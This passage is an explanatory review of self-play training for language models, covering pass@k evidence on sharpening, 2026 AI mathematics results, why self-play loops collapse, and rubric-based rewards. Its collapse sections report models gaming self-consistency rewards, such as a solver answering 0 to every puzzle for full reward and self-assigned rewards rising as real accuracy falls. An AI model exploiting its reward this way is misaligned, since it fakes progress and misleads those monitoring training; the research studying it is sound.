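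The experiment was small, with models of under 25 million parameters trained on up to 34 billion bytes of program output. Human data played a minor part, since the researchers used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Training on artificial grammars designed by people also gave better predictions of text and code. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that self-play can teach patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, but not facts about a particular world, such as the capital of France.

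## Does self-play create new ability or sharpen old ability?

*Absolute Zero* and similar papers mostly report how often a model is right on its first attempt. Training can raise that figure by teaching the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. If self-play only sharpens, a model will stop improving once it reliably solves the problems it could already solve occasionally, however many new tasks it writes.

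### Measuring ability with many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each problem. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. After training, the model has a 60% chance of solving each of four fifths of the problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@1 is now 48%, and its pass@100 is 80%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 80 attempts.

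In this example, training made the first attempt 24 times as likely to succeed but left the model unable to solve a fifth of the problems. Which model is more useful depends on whether anyone can pick out the right answer from a hundred. A programmer with a thorough test suite could run all hundred programs and keep one that passes, but someone asking for medical advice needs the first answer to be right.

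### What happens with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

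A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so the team read the solutions behind the rarest successes. On a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 questions that it got right less than 5% of the time, and it gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely because an answer has to pass every test.

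Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model, which is lower when the base model finds the text more predictable. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 83% on average. On two contest problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical answers. This suggests that training had selected among ways of reasoning the base model already used, though two problems are a very small sample.

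However, training on a stronger model's reasoning can raise the limit. A model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) ran the same kind of test on *Absolute Zero*, using coding models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The self-play models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, although their lead was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that self-play expanded the range of problems these models could solve, and only weak evidence that it narrowed that range. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of self-generated tasks helps to preserve the base model's range. The model's outputs still became less varied during training, but more slowly when the proposer stayed fixed.

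### Zero probability and tiny probability

Some sceptics think this kind of training can only sharpen existing ability, even in principle. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers the model samples. If the base model gives an answer a probability of zero, it will never sample that answer, so training can't reward it. Chae and colleagues apply this argument to *Absolute Zero*, which they treat as RLVR on tasks the proposer supplies. They conclude that self-play can't reach solutions outside the base model's support, the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero.

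The logic is sound, but it rules out almost nothing. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Every finite text is therefore in the support, unless developers cut off the least likely tokens when they sample. Chae and colleagues built on an early version of *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), and the later version makes this point.

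A model's support, the set of outputs it gives nonzero probability, is little help in deciding whether self-play creates ability or sharpens it. AlphaGo Zero's network began with random moves, so every legal game had some probability from the start, including games better than any champion had played. If we call its training sharpening for that reason, then sharpening includes nearly everything people would call learning.

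Training can quickly raise a tiny probability of answering correctly, but it can't raise a probability of exactly zero. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β has e^(1/β) times the starting policy's odds of being correct. With β at 0.43, each round multiplies the odds by about ten. If each round starts from the policy the last one produced, a one-in-a-million chance becomes roughly 50% after six rounds.

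Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can't fall for any k under this ideal rule. The rule multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so no correct answer becomes rarer. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal. One likely cause is that the model uses the same parameters for every question, so strengthening a method that works on one question can suppress a method that works on another. The trained models' answers are also less varied, but Yue and colleagues found that sampling more randomly did not close the gap.

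In real training, finding the first success is also difficult. The ideal rule accounts for every possible answer, whereas GRPO samples perhaps eight. If the chance of success is one in a million, all eight will almost certainly fail, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Training on easier tasks can help a model learn to solve problems it almost never solves at first. Suppose a problem has five steps and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 3.2 million attempts. But if the model practises each step as a separate task, a set of eight attempts at a step will include at least one success to reward about a third of the time. If practice raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time, even though no training sample contained the full solution.

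This is the best theoretical reason to expect more from self-play than from RLVR on a fixed set of hard problems, since a proposer can write the intermediate tasks. The argument holds only if the problem has parts that the model can practise. If one step needs an idea that the model produces once in a million attempts, it will still almost never solve the whole problem, even after mastering the other four steps.

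### Longer runs and harder tasks

NVIDIA's ProRL models went through unusually long reinforcement learning, with measures to keep their answers varied. From time to time, training also reset the reference model for the KL penalty, so the penalty didn't tie the policy to its original starting point. ProRL's developers argue that such training can greatly extend what a model solves in areas where the base model is weak. Several of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tested the claim with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The results for one ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters were as follows:

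| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solved it | 2,388 questions | 175 questions |
| Base model did not | 48 questions | 793 questions |

The model lost more than three questions for each one it gained through training. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly fits the developers' argument. Wu and colleagues also examined puzzles that the developers had singled out as hard for the base model. On three types, including one about colouring a network of 20 points, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On nine others, the base model caught up when given more attempts. For example, it solved none of the dice puzzles with four attempts each, but all of them with 8,192.

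Even the gains don't prove that the base model had no chance of success. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. But for someone who can make only ten attempts, an increase from one in 2,700 to 50% is in practice a new ability.

The mathematics results are a poor test of whether training adds anything. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 99.97% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 8,192 tries. One base model with 7 billion parameters solved every question from the 2025 contest within that many tries, so training could only match or lower its score. On a programming benchmark, where guessing hardly ever works, the RLVR version of the same model solved five questions that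 the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

Training for longer doesn't always help either. Wu and colleagues followed a different 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of ordinary RLVR. Its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, and the number of problems it had lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300.

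Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find out what the model could solve. They picked ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it to imitate a teacher model's solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

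The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a model can extend its abilities on its own. It does suggest that a small amount of help in the right place can be enough to extend them. The important question for self-play is whether a proposer can provide similar help by writing easier tasks instead of solutions.

The Lean experiments of Bailey and colleagues offer some evidence that self-play can create new ability. Self-play proved more theorems than repeated sampling from their original 7-billion-parameter prover, and a proof checker rules out lucky guesses. However, they counted every theorem proved at any point in training, whereas Yue and colleagues tested finished models, which may have lost some abilities they had earlier. For anyone who wants proofs, the running total is more useful, since a proof remains valid even if the model can no longer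 produce it.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that had already been solved, but the leading laboratories' own models have solved open problems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine describes the ideas behind the result as innovative, although people improved on it substantially within weeks.

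On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone in the same area when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

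The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions to the proof. It "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction, and it was so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. It also cites a lot of earlier work, often confusingly. Lean has checked the proof.

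In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic had proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI also proved that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was most surprised by the proof that no method can do better, because he had expected any such proof to be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP.

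These models have gone beyond what people had achieved. But the dispute about sharpening is about how a trained model compares with its own base model, and a result can be new to mathematicians without being impossible for the base model. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 consecutive decisions. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time will finish about one proof in 23,000. At 99.9%, it will finish 37% of them. Making each decision slightly more reliable is sharpening in the strictest sense, but it lets the model prove theorems that it would almost never have proved before.

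The 2026 results therefore undermine the idea that models trained from human text can't get far beyond what people already know, a conclusion readers might draw from Yue and colleagues' measurements. Even if training added no new reasoning steps, combining familiar steps more reliably could lead to results that no person had reached. The 2026 results don't refute the measurements themselves, which concern particular models and training methods.

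### How much came from self-play?

At least four things could have contributed to these results: reinforcement learning on human-written problems, self-play, long searches for each answer, and large numbers of agents working together. OpenAI's account of the October release gives the most information about the last two.

Most of the 372 results seem to have depended little on large teams of agents. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and point out that this is too little for the 10,000-agent teams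 that OpenAI had used before. However, one of the most important results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing power than the average.

Long searches clearly mattered. With several million tokens, a model can try many approaches, drop the ones that fail and check the rest, much as AlphaGo Zero's search improved on its network's first choice of move. OpenAI also searched across problems, giving the model about 4,000 and getting results on roughly 9% of them. Ten major results that it had announced earlier were a selection too. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the team had tried other major problems without success. Selection makes a model look more reliable than it is, but it can't explain how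 the model found a correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

The contribution of training is harder to estimate because OpenAI's announcement describes the computing power spent on the problems but not how the model learned. The best clue comes from the team behind a different OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. Brown also said the team had not trained the model specifically for olympiad problems, according to the programmer Simon Willison. But general-purpose reinforcement learning may or may not include self-generated tasks.

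Raising difficulty gradually doesn't require self-play either. In an earlier project on theorem proving, OpenAI proposed "statement curriculum learning", in which a prover works from easy statements up to hard ones, and people can write those statements.

The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence for what training and search can achieve together, but they are not evidence for self-play in particular. Isolating the effect of self-play would require giving two copies of a model the same computing power and training only one of them on tasks it wrote itself. Bailey and colleagues came close to this comparison with their small prover, and self-play had a modest advantage.

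## Why do self-play loops collapse?

Self-play often improves a language model for a while and then undoes the improvement. In the worst cases, the model loses skills it had before training. Most attempts to prevent this collapse change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the data gate matters more, because it determines which self-generated tasks the model trains on.

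### Seven versions of one loop

Pu and colleagues used puzzles like those in *Absolute Zero*. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver makes 16 attempts to predict what the program prints. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles. The experiment varied three parts of the loop:

- The solver's reward is either grounded or intrinsic. A grounded reward is 1 for matching Python's actual output and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic one is a self-consistency reward, the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
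- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. With a grounded reward, Python's output counts as the correct answer. With an intrinsic one, the proposer's own claim about the output does.
- The gate is on or off. When it is on, a puzzle enters training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any puzzle in a readable format gets in.

The team ran seven of the eight combinations, both on Python and on a small artificial language.

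| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
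| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

A solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well on Python as one graded against the true output, as long as the gate was on. When the gate was turned off, every version lost nearly all its accuracy, and its scores on predicting inputs and writing code collapsed too.

Surprisingly, solvers with a grounded reward also failed. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output can vary between runs, for example because Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time. A solver that predicts one possible order gets no reward if Python printed another. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the solver lost the ability it started with.

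The small language removes that ambiguity. It has 15 operations on two whole numbers, x and y. If x is 5 and y is 3, MAX(x, ADD(y, y)) always gives 6. Without the gate in this language, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy, and only those with an intrinsic reward collapsed. Each test used 150 expressions, so chance can move a score by several points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains with the gate on are less certain.

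### How agreement comes to reward mistakes

Suppose a program prints 14. The solver answers 14 in ten of its 16 attempts, 13 in four and 15 in two. With the intrinsic reward, each 14 gets 10/16, or about 0.63, each 13 gets 0.25 and each 15 gets about 0.13. Only 14 scores above the average of about 0.47, so GRPO makes the correct answer more likely.

If a solver answers 0 on all 16 attempts, each attempt earns the full reward of 1, even though none is correct. A solver that answers 0 to every puzzle therefore earns about twice as much as one that is right on 10 of 16 attempts. GRPO can't correct the mistake, because all 16 rewards are equal.

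Pu and colleagues tracked the solver's average agreement reward minus its true accuracy. In both Python runs that combined an intrinsic solver with no gate, this gap reached its maximum of about 1 within roughly 200 steps. The proposer has no incentive to close this gap, because it earns the most when the solver is always wrong. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by giving the proposer no reward for a puzzle the solver never solves.

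The gate probably helps because, when a program runs, the solver's attempts can agree by tracing the code correctly. If the program crashes, there is no correct output to find, so the attempts can agree only if the solver habitually gives the same answer.

However, without the gate, the intrinsic solver collapsed sooner on Python when the proposer had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts converge on a shared answer more quickly. The true outputs aren't used in the solver's reward, which still measures only agreement among its attempts.

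The evidence for this explanation is thin. The explanation fits awkwardly with the team's other claim, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous puzzles. The two Python runs also finished at almost the same level, and in the small language, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

### When the gate leaks

One experiment tested how strict the gate has to be by letting in a fixed share of the failing programs it would normally reject, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. Letting in 5% raised the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

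An average that also included other kinds of task was 0.329 at the 40% level, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

In theory, when the set of tasks is fixed, training on a faulty gate becomes harmful once the gate accepts bad items more readily than good ones. This gate still accepted every good puzzle and only 40% of the bad ones, so the theory does not predict a breakdown this early. In self-play, though, the bad puzzles also change what the proposer writes next, so early errors lead to more.

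In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of failing programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. But letting in 5% from the start had done almost no harm, so some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new puzzles qualified, and the solver ran out of things to learn from the old ones. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of qualifying puzzles mainly to the proposer's failure to write puzzles of suitable difficulty, so loosening the gate would not have fixed it.

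### Confident mistakes on good questions

Self-consistency rewards can fail even when the questions are sound, though the results with the gate on might suggest otherwise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote on science questions with known answers. On one question, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. Both times, all its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward.

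This kind of collapse can be shallow. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose performance in mathematics had collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. They had mostly learned to insert a wrong final answer, and their reasoning stayed largely intact. Rewarding the model's confidence did wider damage because it concentrated probability on a small set of tokens.

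Collapse can't be detected from the reward alone. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model's self-assigned reward jumped just as its accuracy on held-out tests collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model had improved sharply.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several kinds of intrinsic reward and found that training eventually collapsed with all of them, whatever the settings. The rewards helped at first when the model's confident answers tended to be correct. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, so their gate may have delayed a collapse rather than prevented it.

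*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that confident mistakes do so much harm because that is when majority-vote rewards are least accurate. Suppose 25% of a model's attempts at a question give the right answer, 60% give one wrong answer and 15% give another. A majority vote rewards the most common wrong answer and gives nothing to the right one, so 85% of the attempts get the wrong reward. If training raises the leading mistake to 90% and leaves the right answer with 10%, every attempt gets the wrong reward. When the majority is right, every attempt gets the correct reward.

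One experiment tested which reward errors matter most by training a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because a false reward pushes the model towards a mistake while a missing one only weakens the push towards a correct answer.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

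| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of attempts that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Language-model judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models pooling their answers | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Rewarding each answer by its share of the attempts should soften the errors, and in the example above it cuts the average error from 0.85 to about 0.57. But it produced a weaker model than the majority vote did, so the size of the error isn't the whole explanation. Pooling answers from two models worked much better, since one model may not share the other's confident mistakes. Still, every model trained without correct answers solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model, a sign of the narrowing described in the previous section.

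Developers can add safeguards, such as one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. But the reward still depends on the model's own answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

### Running out of variety

A proposer can also fail by writing the same few kinds of question. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studied this in R-Zero, the loop that uses a majority vote in place of an answer key. Most of the narrowing happened between the first and second of five rounds. By the loop's own measure, the 4-billion-parameter solver's average success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.86, above the 0.7 limit for questions that enter training. By the last round, only 6.4% of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's questions fell within the permitted range.

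Measures of repeated wording did not detect the change. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but a proposer can vary the wording while keeping the same template.

The remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens in each batch of questions, so the proposer can't keep using one fixed phrasing. For the larger model, the solver's average score was 38.9% before training. Five rounds of ordinary self-play raised it only to 39.4%, while five rounds with 25% of tokens blocked raised it to 43.8%. For the smaller model, blocking 15% helped slightly, but blocking 25% made the result worse.

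Making the questions more varied did not make them more reliable. With or without the remedy, the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last, because R-Zero's vote still doesn't distinguish hard questions from badly worded ones.

Outside examples can broaden what a proposer writes. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0. Prompting with all 175 tasks in a sample set raised the score to 29.1, above the samples' own score of 20.0. More varied requests may not teach a model more, and the experiment did not test whether they do.

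Models also fall into habits when they talk to each other, even when they aren't being trained. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When both speakers were copies of one model, their last replies were in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept commenting on the conversation itself, Nemotron became forceful and agreeable, and Grok 4.1 stayed combative. The pattern persisted without the instruction to take opposite sides.

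Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average before comparing the replies, so their result concerns the replies' style more than their subject matter. The subject matter converged too in a case they cite from Anthropic, where more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. An earlier study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), found that such drift was stronger when the task was less constrained. A model trained in a loop on conversations that converge like this would have less and less new material to learn from.

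### What a closed loop would need

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks whether an AI system could keep improving with no new information from outside. Socratic learning is Schaul's name for self-improvement of this kind in language, where a model's outputs become its later inputs. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who debate for thousands of years without going out to observe the world, and argues that their progress could continue under three conditions:

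- Feedback has to be informative and stay in line with the real goal.
- The system's experience has to cover everything that matters for that goal.
- The system needs enough capacity and computing power.

The feedback condition is the hardest to meet because whoever judges the system's real performance is outside it. The system can learn only from an internal substitute for that judge, such as a reward model or a vote, and has no way to correct the substitute's errors. The solver that answered 0 to everything had a flawed substitute, and more training only made it follow that substitute more closely.

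Even good feedback can't reward a better answer that the model never produces, so self-play also needs coverage. R-Zero's coverage fell short when its proposer stopped writing new kinds of questions.

Schaul's suggested solution is a large collection of language games, each with its own rules and scoring. Scoring one narrow game well is easier than writing a single score for everything, and the system could drop games that prove unhelpful. Something still has to decide which games help, but that judgement can be much coarser than marking every answer. Schaul's position paper includes no experiment showing that such a collection would work.

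Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, turn the requirement into a quantity that researchers can estimate. Their measure takes the shortest total description of some data that a given learner could use:

length of the learner's model + surprise that remains with that model

The learnable information in data is the length of the best model of it. A thousand zeros and a thousand coin flips each need only a tiny model, so a learner gains almost nothing from either, although the coin flips also leave a thousand bits of surprise that no learner can reduce. If a set of sentences needs a 300-bit grammar and leaves 200 bits of surprise, a learner can gain only the 300 bits. The amount depends on the learner, since a pattern too complex for a small model looks like noise to it.

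This is also why a model can learn from data it wrote itself. A problem can be easy to create and hard to reverse. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product can take an enormous amount of work. A proposer can use this difference to create problems that the solver has to learn something new to solve.

Liu and colleagues estimated learnable information by measuring how much better a model predicted its training data after learning than on first exposure to each piece. In a loop modelled on *Absolute Zero*, this estimate fluctuated between rounds instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the puzzles became repetitive. They conclude that the proposer and verifier have to improve along with the solver, that the model needs more capacity or thinking time as the data become richer, and that the system has to seek outside information.

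The experiment supports the paper's diagnosis better than its remedy, since the paper doesn't show that a loop with all three features keeps improving. The paper also acknowledges that the measure is new and that a model can learn plenty of structure that doesn't help with the task.

### Does a stronger check mean more improvement?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that such loops learn from. Proof checkers come first, followed by running code, trained judges, and finally the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. The survey finds that systems with higher-ranked signals have shown stronger self-improvement, but calls this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law".

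The order is a convincing guide to which signals are hardest to exploit, but it is less reliable for predicting how a particular loop will turn out. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the judge lowered average accuracy from 25.7% to 13.4%, while the lower-ranked majority vote raised it to 33.0%. A poor judge can do worse than a vote on questions the model usually gets right. Comparing papers also mixes the effect of the signal with that of the subject, since fields with proof checkers and test suites differ from others in many ways.

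The ranking also treats a loop as if it had a single signal. Pu and colleagues' intrinsic solver learned from the weakest kind, but Python had already checked that each puzzle had a definite answer. This strong check on the puzzles made up for the solver's weak reward. But a strong check on the solver's work may not be enough. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, Lean marked every proof correctly, yet the conjecturer still drifted towards useless theorems when no guide scored its work. A loop with a perfect check can also remain stable while training the model toward a goal that is no longer worthwhile.

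### How much outside information is enough?

A self-play loop can be "closed" in the sense that it receives no new information, or in the sense that nothing outside the model judges its output. A Go program receives no new information during self-play, but its rules stay fixed however the network changes, and a proof checker gives a theorem prover a similarly fixed standard. In a loop that relies on a model's votes or self-assessment, the standard changes as the model changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside check tend to degrade, and that practical systems don't need to run without one.

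One way to open a self-play loop is to bring in outside documents. In SPICE, the proposer reads a document from a fixed collection and writes a question with an answer, and the solver answers without seeing the document. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the open web, using a growing tree of topics to guide the search for pages. It compared SPICE and WIST with R-Zero on mathematics and general reasoning.

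| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero, no documents | SPICE, fixed collection | WIST, open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Adding documents raised R-Zero's scores by 0.5 to 2.7 points, so most of the early gain didn't depend on outside text. Final scores can't show whether documents would prevent a later collapse. Documents also don't guarantee correct answers, because the proposer can misread them.

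According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how little outside information a loop needs. They cite one experiment, by DeVilling, in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without an outside check. The amount of new content fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round restarted progress. The models were not being trained, so the result is weak evidence of how often a training loop would need such a check.

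The leaking gate comes closer to an answer for training, since the loop still worked when 20% of failing programs got through, but not when 40% did. Those limits come from one small model predicting the output of Python programs, where an outside check takes a fraction of a second. For tasks that need a person or a laboratory to check them, the number of checks a loop requires could determine whether self-play is worth running.

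## Can self-play work on tasks with no checkable answer?

Self-play has improved language models on open-ended tasks, but mostly where researchers found some part of the task that a judge could check. No program can mark an essay or a piece of advice, so training needs another source of reward. Researchers have tried written criteria, the model's own probabilities, and debates between two copies of a model. A survey by Yu and colleagues found that self-play studies are concentrated in subjects with verifiable answers.

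### Replacing one grade with several criteria

A judge that gives a whole answer one grade is easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues collected 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge about which of two answers was better. Nine judges, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the better answer 47% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance. With a rubric to follow, they averaged 75%. The researchers chose the examples to expose bias, so judges should do better on ordinary answers. But even with a rubric, the judges were wrong a quarter of the time, so a policy trained on their grades would still have many errors to exploit.

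*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such criteria for training. For each question in medicine or science, a strong language model writes a list of weighted criteria, guided by a reference answer. (A rubric of this kind belongs to one question, unlike a written constitution, which sets general principles for a model.) A judge then decides which criteria an answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

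Suppose a rubric for an answer about chest pain gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for naming the likely causes and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that does the first two but is full of jargon scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The training target still comes from people's questions, the reference answers and the criteria the strong model writes into the rubric. The method also needs a supply of questions and a model good enough to write the rubrics.

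### Hiding a document from the solver

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, replaced both with self-play. Three copies of one starting model act as challenger (the proposer), solver and judge. In each round:

1. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task, such as a summary, a plan or an essay.
2. The judge reads the task and the documents, and writes three to five criteria.
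3. The solver receives only the task. It searches Wikipedia for what it needs and writes an answer.
4. The judge decides, yes or no, whether the answer meets each criterion. The share it meets is the rubric score.

Training updates the challenger and then the solver, but the judge never changes.

One article was about the *El Faro*, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015. After one round of training, the challenger asked which hurricane sank the ship and how many people died. After three rounds, it looked up the official investigation and asked whether the sinking was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. A judge with the investigation's findings can check whether the answer mentions the captain's route, the owner's poor safety management and the ship's unrepaired hull.

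The judge doesn't need better judgment than the solver, because it has access to documents hidden from the solver. These documents also supply learnable information, which loops without outside material tend to run out of. They help less when two answers include the same facts, because the judge still has to decide which answer weighs them more sensibly.

The challenger earns most when the solver does moderately well. If g is the average rubric score over eight attempts, then

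challenger's reward = 0.5 × format score + gate × (1 − |2g − 1|)

The gate is 1 if the judge considers the task relevant to the document and clear about which people or things it refers to, and 0 otherwise. The difficulty term has the same shape as the one in *Explorer-Zero*, peaking at 0.5. But an average rubric score of 0.5 is less informative than a success rate of 50%. Half the attempts might meet every criterion and the other half none, which gives GRPO a strong training signal. Or every attempt might meet exactly half the criteria, in which case the scores are all equal and the solver learns nothing from them.

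The solver's reward is

solver's reward = L × rubric score + 0.5 × format score + 0.1 × search score

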